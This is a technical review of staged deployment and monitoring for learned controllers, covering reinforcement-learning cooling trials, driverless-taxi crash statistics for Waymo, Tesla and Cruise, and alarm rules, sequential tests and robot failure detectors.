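Luo and colleagues give much better evidence about performance, because they alternated daily between the old controller and the new policy. In 2021, they tested the two on cooling plants for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both controllers therefore faced similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. The team also limited the comparison to hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load.

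The policy used 9% less energy than the old controller at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the old controller while preparing the buildings for the trial, which made it slightly harder to beat than a typical baseline. Luo and colleagues plot results over time for one site, where the savings grew during the trial. They offer three possible reasons: the policy had more data to learn from, engineers had fixed software faults, and cooler autumn weather left more room for improvement. The policy did best in cool weather and at low load, which supports the weather explanation, but the trial does not show how much each factor contributed. The plot also shows cumulative savings since the first day, which makes it hard to see how the policy did in any single week.

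The facility manager wanted the policy to match the old controller within a few weeks, but alternating between the two halves the most useful data, which is collected while the policy is in control. At about 300 samples a day in total, the policy would collect only about 3,000 in three weeks.

The old controller's logs were poor training data because it had rarely varied its settings, so the team's model often learned not to use them. Even with hand-chosen inputs, the model did not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, although these pumps use a lot of power. The team therefore trained it only on data from days when the new policy was running.

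Shadow mode alone would not have caught this fault. In shadow mode, engineers can compare the model's predictions only with what happens under the old controller, where ignoring the settings does no harm, so the prediction errors would look small until the policy took over. The team caught the fault by changing one setting at a time, and any plant could require that test before a policy controls anything.

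Comparing the two controllers' decisions also helped the engineers find limits that were too tight. Several times, they noticed that the old controller had taken an action that the new policy would have chosen if its limits had allowed it. They worked with Trane, the plant's equipment supplier, to relax those limits. Without such comparisons, a policy with needlessly tight limits would look less capable than it was.

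The trial has an important gap in its evidence about the first weeks. The team excluded the two hours after every handover from the analysis to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. This is sensible for comparing energy use, but it removes the period when the policy first takes over a plant that another controller has been running, which happened about 45 times at each site. It also removes the two hours after the policy hands back control, when the old controller may be dealing with problems the policy caused. If the team excluded the same hours from the safety results, any violations in those hours would be missing. Reporting the excluded hours separately would have preserved this evidence without affecting the energy comparison.

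Daily alternation can also hide faults that build up over several days, such as uneven use of the chillers, because the policy runs the plant for only a day at a time before the old controller takes over for the next 24 hours. Before moving to full control, an operator could lengthen the turns to a week or two, although the two controllers would then run under less similar weather.

### Wider control in data centres

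Data centres are a natural place to test staged autonomy because they contain many similar machines, which a company can hand over to automated control a few at a time. Published evidence is still limited. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms.

Google moved from advice to automatic control of its data centre cooling in two years. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system introduced in 2016 that recommended cooling settings to operators. The operators learned from it, for example, to spread the cooling over more equipment. But they found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether they could get the same savings without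 the manual work. So Google let the system set the equipment directly, every five minutes.

Their complaint shows a practical limit of advisory mode. With a recommendation every five minutes, a person would have to judge 288 a day. ENEOS could sustain advisory mode for six months because its operators were already adjusting the valves about 96 times a day, so the advice replaced existing work. In a building that already runs automatically, reviewing advice is extra work, which gives operators a reason to end the phase early or stop reading the recommendations closely.

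Google deliberately kept the automatic system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings. Efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when automatic control began and about 30% better nine months later. Gamble and Gao credit the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. However, their graph shows an average over the previous twelve months, so a bad first two weeks would barely affect it. The comparison also relies on historical data, without alternating days with and without automatic control to account for changes in weather or equipment.

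Google's earlier claim that its 2016 system cut cooling energy by 40% had the same weakness. Jadhav and Liu recount that other researchers criticised it because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it. Gamble and Gao do not call the newer system reinforcement learning, though Luo and colleagues say that system is similar to their own algorithm.

Zhan and colleagues inspected their policy's commands before connecting it to two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. At first, the operator let the policy control only four of the 10 or 11 cooling units in each room. After those tests went well, it allowed six, and later all of them. The software also averaged each command with the previous four, so a sudden wrong command would take effect gradually.

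The tests totaled more than 2,000 hours in 2024. Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14–21% and no violations of safety or operating limits. When the policy controlled four or six units, it saved 15–18% in one room and 14–16% in the other. When it controlled all units, it saved 21% and 20%, respectively.

The safety record is more impressive. At one decision every five minutes, 2,000 hours contain about 24,000 decisions. If these were independent, a run without violations would make a true violation rate above about 0.0125% unlikely, far below the 1% in the running example. Readings taken five minutes apart are closely related, so the evidence is weaker, but a policy with a bad first month would have been unlikely to produce such a record.

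Partial control probably made the policy look safer in the early tests than it was. While the policy ran four units, the others stayed on their old controllers, which would have reacted if the air had become too warm, so its mistakes might have appeared only as extra work for the neighbouring units. The later tests with all units therefore matter more, but the longest lasted only a little over two days, compared with two weeks for the team's run with four units.

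The energy savings reported for the full-control tests in October and November also need some care, because the baseline comes from a few hours in May. The company that supported the trial also employs some of the paper's authors and helped to fund it. But the team compared the policy with the old controllers immediately before and after a handover in each room, and energy use relative to server load fell both times. A real saving is therefore likely, though its size is less certain than in the alternating trial of Luo and colleagues.

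### What staging does to the 78 violations

If the policy improves only through its own experience, alternating days with the old controller spreads the running example's 78 extra violations over 60 calendar days instead of 30, without reducing the total. The average falls from 2.6 a day to 1.3, which may make the violations harder to notice.

Alternating between the policy and the old controller helps when engineers use the extra time to fix the cause of the violations. Suppose the cause is a badly calibrated sensor, which engineers need 14 calendar days to find and repair, regardless of which controller is running the plant. Suppose also that the repair lowers the policy's violation rate to that of the old controller.

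| Plan | Days in control before the fault ends | Extra violations |
|---|---|---|
| Every day, no repair | 30 | 78 |
| Alternate days, no repair | 30 | 78 |
| Every day, repair after 14 days | 14 | 36 |
| Alternate days, repair after 14 days | 7 | 18 |
| Suspended after 3 days in control, until repaired | 3 | 8 |

In the last row, the operator puts the policy in control for three days and then applies a test. Over the 864 decisions made in that time, the old controller would average 0.9 violations and the new policy 8.6. If the operator suspends any policy with more than two violations, the faulty new policy passes less than 1% of the time, while a policy as safe as the old controller fails about 6% of the time. Requiring zero violations would be a mistake, because a policy as safe as the old controller would have at least one in three days more often than not.

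The test works this well only because the hypothetical policy is ten times worse than the old controller and its violations are independent. Real violations tend to cluster, such as on a hot afternoon or after a machine trips. If the policy fails only above 30°C, a three-day test in mild weather would miss the problem, and the operator would need to repeat the test when the weather changes.

Suspension prevents more violations than alternation here, and it works equally well if the three days are consecutive. Alternation, however, allows a fair comparison, because if the old controller also has a bad week, the weather is a likely cause. If the finished policy saves $200 a day, three months of alternation give up 45 days of savings, or $9,000. That results in 18 fewer violations than daily control with a repair after 14 days, so each violation avoided costs $500. Alternation costs much less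 if the operator ends it once the fault is repaired and the policy has passed the test.

The calculation also assumes that a fault appears as soon as the policy takes control. If a fault can appear only when the policy controls every machine, or runs for a week without a break, the early steps merely postpone it. The operator then faces the risks of the first weeks again at the last step, despite a long and reassuring record from the earlier ones.

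## Staged release of driverless taxis

Driverless taxi companies also hand over control in steps, but on public streets, where one bad decision can kill someone. They train much of the driving software on recorded drives and in simulators, and each car then runs a frozen policy until the next update. The software usually combines learned parts with hand-written rules and maps, and its training may make little use of rewards. The first weeks still pose the same problem as in a plant, because nobody knows the policy's crash rate until it has driven many miles.

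### How operators widen exposure

A release usually begins with a safety driver behind the wheel to take over when the car makes a mistake. The company then removes the driver, often while the cars are empty or carry only employees, and later opens the service to the public. After that it adds streets, hours and cities. Each addition can bring situations that were rare or absent in training, so the problems of the first weeks can recur.

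Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began carrying the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a small Austin service in 2024. Waymo's driverless cars covered 70,000 miles in San Francisco in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024, according to *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). The driverless cars stayed off motorways throughout that period.

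Software updates widen exposure much faster. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) treats each release as a sudden change in the risk an insurer covers, and cites 170.7 million driverless Waymo miles by the end of 2025. Waymo reports 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, so the fleet averaged nearly 4 million miles a week over those six months. At that pace, a new version installed in every car would cover as many miles in five days as Waymo drove without drivers in its first two calendar years in San Francisco.

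A fault in that version would also be in every car at once. In 2025, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because faulty software made them hit chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Sending an update to a few cars first limits the damage from such a fault, as does starting service in a city with only a few cars.

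### Which crashes the policy causes

A crash is not always the learned policy's fault. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was caused by a wheel coming off. In other robotaxi crashes, a person was driving. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes one in which a remote operator drove a Tesla up a kerb and into a metal fence.

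*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts five Tesla crashes that happened while remote drivers were in control. Tesla reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five, and two of the reports mentioned the remote driver only in the written description. A researcher who used only the coded fields would blame the policy for a person's steering. In four of the crashes, though, the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself, so the policy had contributed by getting stuck.

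Researchers usually count every crash involving a driverless car, whoever caused it, and compare the rate per mile with that of human drivers. They include crashes for which another driver is legally at fault because a car that brakes at odd moments may get hit from behind more often. The resulting rate describes the whole service, including its cars, remote staff and software.

### Waymo's crashes by city and year

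Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Throughout the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, the rules covered even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Human drivers, by contrast, leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

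To make the two comparable, Teoh and colleagues took 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or involved no real crash. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. An airbag deployment always counted, but damage to an expensive sensor did not count by itself. They kept 159 incidents, including both clear and doubtful cases.

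Waymo's vehicles were in 89 of the 159 crashes, 64 of them while driverless. The driverless crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding motorways, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). No other company released enough mileage data to calculate a rate.

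The table breaks down the driverless crashes. Its intervals treat crashes as independent events, and all rates are per million miles.

| City and year | Waymo crashes | Million miles | Waymo's rate | 95% interval | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix 2021 | 1 | 0.328 | 3.05 | 0.1–17 | 4.42 |
| Phoenix 2022 | 0 | 0.454 | 0 | 0–8.1 | 4.21 |
| Phoenix 2023 | 10 | 6.52 | 1.53 | 0.7–2.8 | 4.56 |
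| Phoenix 2024 | 20 | 20.9 | 0.96 | 0.6–1.5 | 5.55 |
| San Francisco 2022 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0–53 | 2.55 |
| San Francisco 2023 | 6 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 0.9–5.3 | 2.72 |
| San Francisco 2024 | 19 | 13.5 | 1.41 | 0.8–2.2 | 2.03 |
| Los Angeles 2023 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0–26 | 4.09 |
| Los Angeles 2024 | 6 | 5.03 | 1.19 | 0.4–2.6 | 3.93 |
| Austin 2024 | 2 | 0.555 | 3.60 | 0.4–13 | 3.48 |

The study's main weakness is that its crash counts depend on judgment. As a check, the team searched the federal records for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the crashes it had called reportable and 16% of the others. The human crash rates also cover whole urban areas, while Waymo drove in only part of each. The 81% reduction in injury crashes is partly due to empty cars, since 31 of the 64 had nobody inside to get hurt.

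### Looking for a risky start

Austin has the highest Waymo rate in the table, slightly above the human one, but it is based on only two crashes, too few to show that the first year was dangerous. The interval runs from a third of Waymo's overall rate to ten times that rate. One fewer crash would have halved the Austin figure to 1.8. If Waymo had been just as safe in Austin as in its other three cities, there would still have been about a 15% chance of two or more crashes in that many miles.

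In San Francisco and Los Angeles, there were no crashes in the first calendar year, but mileage there was also very low. If Waymo's cars in San Francisco in 2022 had been ten times as likely to crash as they were in 2024, they would have averaged one crash in their 70,000 miles, with a 37% chance of none. Starting with few miles limits the harm but also leaves very little data. Pooling the first calendar years in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin gives two crashes in 765,000 miles, or 2.6 per million, with an interval from 0.3 to 9.4, which is consistent with either a risky start or a safe one.

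The evidence of improvement is slightly better for later years. Between 2023 and 2024, Waymo's crash rate fell from 2.44 to 1.41 in San Francisco and from 1.53 to 0.96 in Phoenix. If neither rate had changed, we would expect about 11 of the two cities' 55 crashes to have happened in 2023, but 16 did. Chance would produce an excess that large about 7% of the time. The rate probably fell, but 2023 was already Waymo's second calendar year in San Francisco and its fourth in Phoenix, so the fall is little evidence about the first weeks in either city.

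The streets on which fleets drove also changed. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, describes an earlier study of one driverless fleet in San Francisco. Early testing took place in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, the fleet drove more in dense areas, and the expected human crash rate on its routes was over 30% higher than the county's. A fleet can therefore have a low crash rate in its first year because its streets are easy, and when it expands, its crash rate may stay flat even though its driving has improved. Comparing the fleet with human drivers on the same streets at the same hours would separate the effect of the streets from that of the driving.

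Nobody outside the companies can examine a driverless taxi service's first month in a city, because even Waymo's published mileage in the study by Teoh and colleagues covers whole years. The researchers recommend requiring companies to report mileage monthly for each location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.

More recent figures are for a large, established service. Waymo reports that, up to June 2026, its taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes in five metropolitan areas than human drivers would have had. This is the company's own analysis, but its injury figure is close to the 81% that Teoh and colleagues found independently. An average over 270 million miles could easily hide a high crash rate in the first 100,000 miles in a new city.

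### Tesla with monitors aboard

When Tesla opened its Austin service to passengers in June 2025, each car carried a safety monitor, an employee who could stop it. Gioino (2026) reports in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* that the fleet had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or about one every 57,000 miles.

The "4x worse" figure comes from a Tesla estimate that an average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would mean about 3.5 collisions over the same distance. Gioino also uses a figure of one crash per 500,000 miles, which makes Tesla's rate more than eight times the human one. But EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) points out that the 500,000-mile figure includes only crashes reported to the police. When unreported crashes are included, people crash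 about once per 200,000 miles, and Tesla's rate is 3.5 times theirs.

Comparing Tesla's 17.5 with Waymo's 1.28 would be even more misleading, because Tesla's 14 crashes include minor contacts that Teoh and colleagues would have excluded. If 22% of the 14 were police-reportable, as in their sample, Tesla's rate would be about 4 per million. The share could be higher, since NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial incidents in June 2025. On the other hand, the 17 Tesla crashes in Austin that EVwire lists up to March 2026 had an average speed of only 5.9 mph, and in several of them another vehicle hit a stationary Tesla. Tesla's comparable rate is probably closer to 4 than to 17.5, but even a rate of 4 would be above the human rate of 3.48 in Austin.

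Monitors make these numbers harder to interpret. Electrek (2026) argues that they presumably prevented some crashes, so the software alone would have done worse. Plant operators distort a policy's record in the same way when they reject its bad advice. A monitor can also cause a crash by intervening badly, but monitors are there to catch mistakes, so Electrek is probably right that they reduced crashes overall.

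Outsiders could not check much of this at the time. Tesla withheld the written descriptions of its crashes as confidential business information, and its report on a crash in July 2025 at first listed only property damage. The company later amended it to add that someone had gone to hospital.

### What zero incidents can prove

Tesla began removing safety monitors in January 2026, starting with one car in a small part of Austin. On 22 July, its head of AI said the driverless fleet had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

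Zero incidents do not imply a rate of zero. If incidents happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in m miles is

P(none) = e^(−λm)

The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies λm = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. So with 95% confidence

λ ≤ 3 / m

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 380,000 miles, it gives an upper limit of one incident per 127,000 miles, or 7.9 per million. If "notable" meant police-reportable, Tesla's clean record would be compatible with a rate more than twice that of human drivers in Austin.

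By the same rule, a fleet would need to drive about 860,000 miles without a police-reportable crash to show that its rate was below the human 3.48 per million miles. Waymo's 555,000 miles in Austin in 2024 would have been too few even if neither crash had happened. Deaths are far rarer. Scanlon and colleagues give a US average of 1.20 per 100 million miles in 2024, so a fleet would need 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower.

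All this assumes that someone defined a "notable" incident before counting. The rule of three does not apply if a company decides whether each event was notable after looking at it. According to Motorhead, a commentator critical of Tesla, the federal data list three driverless Tesla crashes a month from May to July 2026. These crashes were serious enough for Tesla to report, but it may have considered all of them too minor to count as notable.

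### The latest federal data on Tesla

Motorhead's count, published on 24 November 2026, covers crashes up to September. It includes 19 crashes with monitors aboard and 24 without, over nearly 2 million driverless miles. The driverless rate is about 12 crashes per million miles, with an interval from 8 to 18. For the 14 earlier crashes with monitors, the interval is 10 to 29 per million. The intervals overlap, so the totals show no jump in the crash rate when the monitors left. A small increase could have gone undetected, since the first driverless car kept to a small area and may have had easier streets.

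Driverless crashes rose to nine in August and six in September, which Motorhead presents as a decline in safety, but mileage grew even faster. If the fleet had driven about 450,000 miles by the end of July, the nine crashes up to then would be a rate of 20 per million miles, and the 15 in August and September a rate of about 10. The policy therefore probably crashed less often per mile, even though monthly crashes increased. In the excess-harm formula, total harm can rise even as the policy improves, if exposure grows faster than the violation rate falls.

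The federal list also mixes very different events, so a simple count gives hitting a pothole the same weight as a high-speed collision. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a driverless Tesla that hit a pothole at 29 mph in Dallas in September. A passenger later claimed to have sought medical care, and the record classes the event as a minor injury with hospitalisation.

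On 3 September, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, and NHTSA said the next day that it was evaluating the launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). By mid-November, federal data included eight Cybercab crashes, four in driverless cars and four in supervised versions with steering wheels (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). One crash happened at 0.4 mph and another at 53 mph. The Cybercab's mileage is not public, so its crash rate cannot be calculated.

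The Cybercab service in Austin initially stopped at 11 pm, but Tesla now offers rides around the clock in all its cities. If the crash rate rises, it will be hard to tell whether the new car, the darkness or the new streets caused it. Changing one thing at a time would make the cause easier to find but would slow the expansion.

Some violations never appear in crash data. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's estimated 1,000 robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA, 2026). The petition linked to videos but cited no crashes, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, the fleet could violate this constraint every school day for months before anyone got hurt.

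### Cruise and the conditions for expansion

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, lost its permission to run driverless cars in California in October 2023 and stopped all driverless operations that month. Another vehicle had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her and probably made her injuries worse. NHTSA later announced a consent order because the company had failed to report the crash fully.

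Teoh and colleagues count 38 police-reportable driverless crashes for Cruise in 2023, compared with 16 for Waymo. Cruise's cars may have been more dangerous or may just have driven more, and outsiders can't tell which without Cruise's mileage. Over the whole study, the team judged the Cruise car a definite or possible main contributor in 22% of its driverless crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo, but that difference is too small to show whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous.

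A condition based on crashes per mile would probably not have caught the fault that ended the service. An event that occurs once in 10 million miles has a 90% chance of not occurring in the first million. Operators therefore need to test what the car does after a collision, on a closed track or in simulation, before they expand. They need to do this even if the car has a safety driver. In 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and that crash also led to the end of Uber's driverless programme.

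The reporting failure matters just as much, because regulators decide on expansion largely from what companies tell them. If a company leaves part of a serious crash out of its report, its reassuring reports on other crashes become less credible too. Full crash reports and monthly mileage would be reasonable conditions for adding cars or cities, since regulators and researchers can't check any of the other conditions without them.

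### How far one city's record predicts another's

A company entering a new city has no crashes there to learn from, so it has to rely partly on its record elsewhere. Insurers face the same difficulty when they set a price. They use *credibility theory*, which combines a city's own record with the average of all cities. In the simplest version of Jang's model, the estimate is

log(estimate) = Z log(city's own rate) + (1 − Z) log(average rate)

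Z = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1)

where N is the number of crashes in the city and τ² measures how much the true rates differ between cities. Z is near 0 when a city has few crashes, or when all cities are so alike that the average is a good guide. It approaches 1 when a city has many crashes and cities differ a lot.

Jang fitted a fuller model to 648 reported Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The weight on each city's own data ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so even with that many miles, more than half of each estimate came from the other cities. Austin, for example, had two crashes in 2024, a rate of 3.6 per million miles, compared with about 1.25 in the other three cities. A weight of 0.12 would give Austin an estimate of 1.4, and a weight of 0.46 would give 2.0, both of which seem better guesses than 3.6.

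Combining cities in this way predicted crashes much better than treating each one separately. Jang also tried giving more weight to cities with similar roads, using a neural network to measure the similarity. This idea is plausible but unproven, since software trained mainly in Phoenix might do worse in San Francisco's denser streets, but Jang had only four cities and calculated that it would take about twelve to detect any advantage over simpler pooling.

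The IIHS data suggest that Waymo's crash rate carries over to new cities better than its percentage advantage over human drivers does. Over the whole study, Waymo's rate ranged from 1.10 to 1.56 crashes per million miles across Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, while the human rate ranged from 2.40 to 4.63. As a result, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Part of that difference comes from reporting rules, since the damage threshold for a police report was $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California. A company that promised a new city a 68% reduction would be assuming that the city's drivers crash, and report their crashes, at the average rate of the earlier cities.

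Old mileage also becomes less relevant as the software changes. By Jang's reasoning, Waymo's software in mid-2023 and mid-2024 posed different risks, so a long record may describe a policy that is no longer in use. A small fleet produces new evidence slowly. At Waymo's average rate, a fleet that drives 100,000 miles a month would have a police-reportable crash about every eight months. The operator would have to judge the first weeks by more frequent events, such as hard braking, traffic violations and requests for remote help.

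## Monitoring and fallback

Some faults will get past pessimistic training, filters and staged release, so operators also need a monitor that raises an alarm when a live policy performs badly and a *fallback* that takes over, usually the previous controller or a safe stop. How much harm this prevents depends on how early the alarm comes and whether the fallback can handle the situation at that point.

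### Warning signs

Some signals can give a warning before the policy acts. Engineers can measure how far the current readings are from the training data, for example with the squared *Mahalanobis distance*:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current readings, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ records how much each reading varied and which ones varied together. At a cooling plant, hot days and light cooling loads may both be common but rarely coincide. When they do, d² is large, although neither reading is unusual by itself.

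| Signal | Earliest warning | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings unlike the training data | Before the action | Bad decisions in familiar situations |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | Before the action | Errors that all the networks share |
| Returns below the value estimate | Once enough rewards have arrived | Harm that the reward leaves out |
| Near misses | Before a violation, if trouble builds slowly | Sudden failures |
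| Violations | When the harm has begun | Harm outside the listed limits |
| Human takeovers | When a person notices and acts | Problems people overlook or hesitate over |

Checking value estimates against returns can be slow. Engineers can quickly check a 15-minute forecast like that of Luo and colleagues, but to check a value estimate with a discount factor of 0.99, they would have to wait a full day for 94% of the weighted rewards.

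Near misses provide evidence sooner than violations because they are more frequent. Suppose the water temperature comes within half a degree of its limit ten times as often as it exceeds the limit. If both rates rise tenfold, violations go from two a week to three a day, but near misses go from three a day to 29, which an operator would notice within hours.

Takeovers depend on whether people feel free to intervene, as the ENEOS operators' phone calls suggest. Takeovers are also hard to interpret later without a record of their context. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to giving automated software workflows more autonomy, recommends saving each prediction when the system makes it and recording whether a person or a program made any later correction.

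### Choosing a threshold

In the running example, the incumbent breaks a temperature limit about twice a week (0.1% of decisions) and the new policy about three times a day (1%). Suppose the operator returns control to the incumbent after any day with three or more violations. If violations are independent, this alarm goes off about once in 310 days at the incumbent's rate, and after 1.8 days on average at the new policy's rate. The new policy then causes about 5 extra violations, compared with 78 without the alarm.

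The reduction lasts only if engineers repair the fault before reconnecting the policy. If they instead restart the policy after each alarm, and it improves only through 30 days of its own experience, the alarm will go off about 16 times and the total will return to 78.

The table compares other rules. In its last two rows, the average number of violations is unchanged, but violations come in runs of six, so each incident keeps the water too warm for half an hour.

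| Violations | Alarm rule | Time between false alarms | Days to detect the bad policy | Extra violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Two in a day | 29 days | 1.3 | 3 |
| Separate | Three in a day | 310 days | 1.8 | 5 |
| Separate | Four in a day | 12 years | 3.1 | 8 |
| Runs of six | Three in a day | 21 days | 2.6 | 7 |
| Runs of six | Two separate runs in a day | 2.5 years | 12 | 31 |

A threshold of four almost eliminates false alarms in exchange for three more violations, but it is slow to catch a policy that is only moderately bad. If the new policy breaks the limit on 0.3% of decisions, a threshold of three takes two and a half weeks to detect it and allows 10 extra violations, while a threshold of four takes 85 days and allows 49. A mild fault can do more harm than a severe one because it goes unnoticed for longer.

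Clustering makes false alarms more frequent. When violations come in runs of six, one ordinary incident sets off the three-a-day alarm, so it goes off every three weeks even if nothing is wrong. If each investigation takes the policy offline for three days, the plant goes without it about one day in eight. Counting runs instead of individual violations solves this, but detection then takes 12 days. Engineers should check the incumbent's logs to see how violations cluster before choosing a rule.

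### Tests that stay valid when checked every day

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if engineers use it once. If they test each day's data separately for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. If they instead retest all the data collected so far each day, the chance is lower, but it keeps rising for as long as they continue testing. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix applied such tests repeatedly to new software, and that this can produce an unacceptable number of false alarms.

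*Sequential tests* remain valid however often someone checks them. One kind treats evidence as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and bets against the claim that the policy breaks the limit on at most 0.1% of decisions. In the running example, a suitable bet multiplies the money by 10 after each violation and by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, after each decision without one. At a true rate of 0.1%, the average multiplier is

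0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × (0.99/0.999) = 1

so the gambler gains nothing on average. A result called *Ville's inequality* then says that the chance of the money ever reaching 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the operator raises the alarm when it reaches 20. If the policy is bad from the start, that takes about a day.

A fault that appears later takes longer to detect. While violations occur at the normal rate, the gambler's money typically shrinks about sevenfold a day, so almost nothing is left after 30 good days. The gambler would then need about 15 bad days to reach 20, during which the policy would cause about 39 extra violations.

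CUSUM, a method from 1954, in effect resets the gambler's total to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This lets it detect a change quickly no matter when the change happens, but it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, so designers control the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one. The three-a-day rule is also certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) keeps the stronger guarantee by dividing the initial money among many gamblers who start at different times. In a simplified version, the gambler who starts on day k gets a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), and the shares add up to 1. If a fault begins on day 31, that day's gambler has 1/992 of the money and must multiply it by almost 20,000. At the bad rate, this takes between two and three days instead of 15.

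The method detects changes in a model's inputs. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, it did so two to five times faster than earlier tests of its kind. The same work proves that a fixed limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm makes some extra delay unavoidable, and that the delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the fault. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that, within one family of statistics, the sum of the shares controls the chance of ever raising a false alarm and the largest share controls the average time between false alarms.

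The simple rule of raising an alarm after three violations in a day may be good enough for a plant's first month. If violations are independent, the rule has a 9% chance of raising a false alarm in 30 normal days. Over a year the chance is about 69%, so the sequential test becomes more useful the longer the monitor runs.

### Failure detectors for robots

Recent tests of failure detectors mostly use camera-guided robot arms. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the policy's internal signals during successful and failed runs, then uses it to score new runs. On simulated tasks left out of training, a failed run scored higher than a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best older method reached 74%.

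Engineers set the threshold from the scores of successful runs, choosing a level that at most, say, 5% of new successful runs should exceed. This guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the old ones, which is doubtful in a policy's first weeks. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set a detector of this type to a 5% false-alarm rate and measured an average rate of 26.5% in new tests.

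Detectors that raise alarms earlier tend to be less accurate. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, compared methods by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that triggered no alarm. With one policy, a detector based on the uncertainty of the policy's actions raised its alarm 16% of the way through failed runs on average, but its balanced accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing. With another policy, a detector that also checked for unfamiliar images reached 81%, but it raised its alarm 81% of the way through on average, counting missed failures as alarms at the end of the run.

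Their own method assesses the current image and predicts where the policy's next actions will lead. Across four simulated settings, it averaged 80% balanced accuracy and raised alarms, on average, 41% of the way through a run. On a real robot, its balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates. For folding cloth, an older detector did slightly better when the score also counted how early the alarms came.

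Combining signals involves a similar trade-off. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm if either the Mahalanobis distance of the policy's internal activations from their training values or the inconsistency between successive plans is high. The policy carries out only the first few movements of each plan before planning again, and the detector measures inconsistency by comparing the leftover movements with the new plan. Both signals were tested on six real tasks. On a block task, inconsistency scored 0.95 out of 1 and the distance 0.73, while on a drawer task with another policy they scored 0.83 and 0.90. The combination scored 0.81 and 0.91 on these tasks, so it was more dependable across tasks but not always better than the best single signal.

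*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) instead requires both of its signals to be high, because an unfamiliar image often doesn't lead to failure and a successful policy may be briefly uncertain. Suppose two independent signals each catch 80% of failures and go off in 10% of good runs. Accepting either signal catches 96% of failures but raises false alarms in 19% of good runs. Requiring both catches 64% of failures, with false alarms in 1% of good runs. Accepting either suits a machine that can pause with little disruption, while requiring both is better when every stop is highly disruptive.

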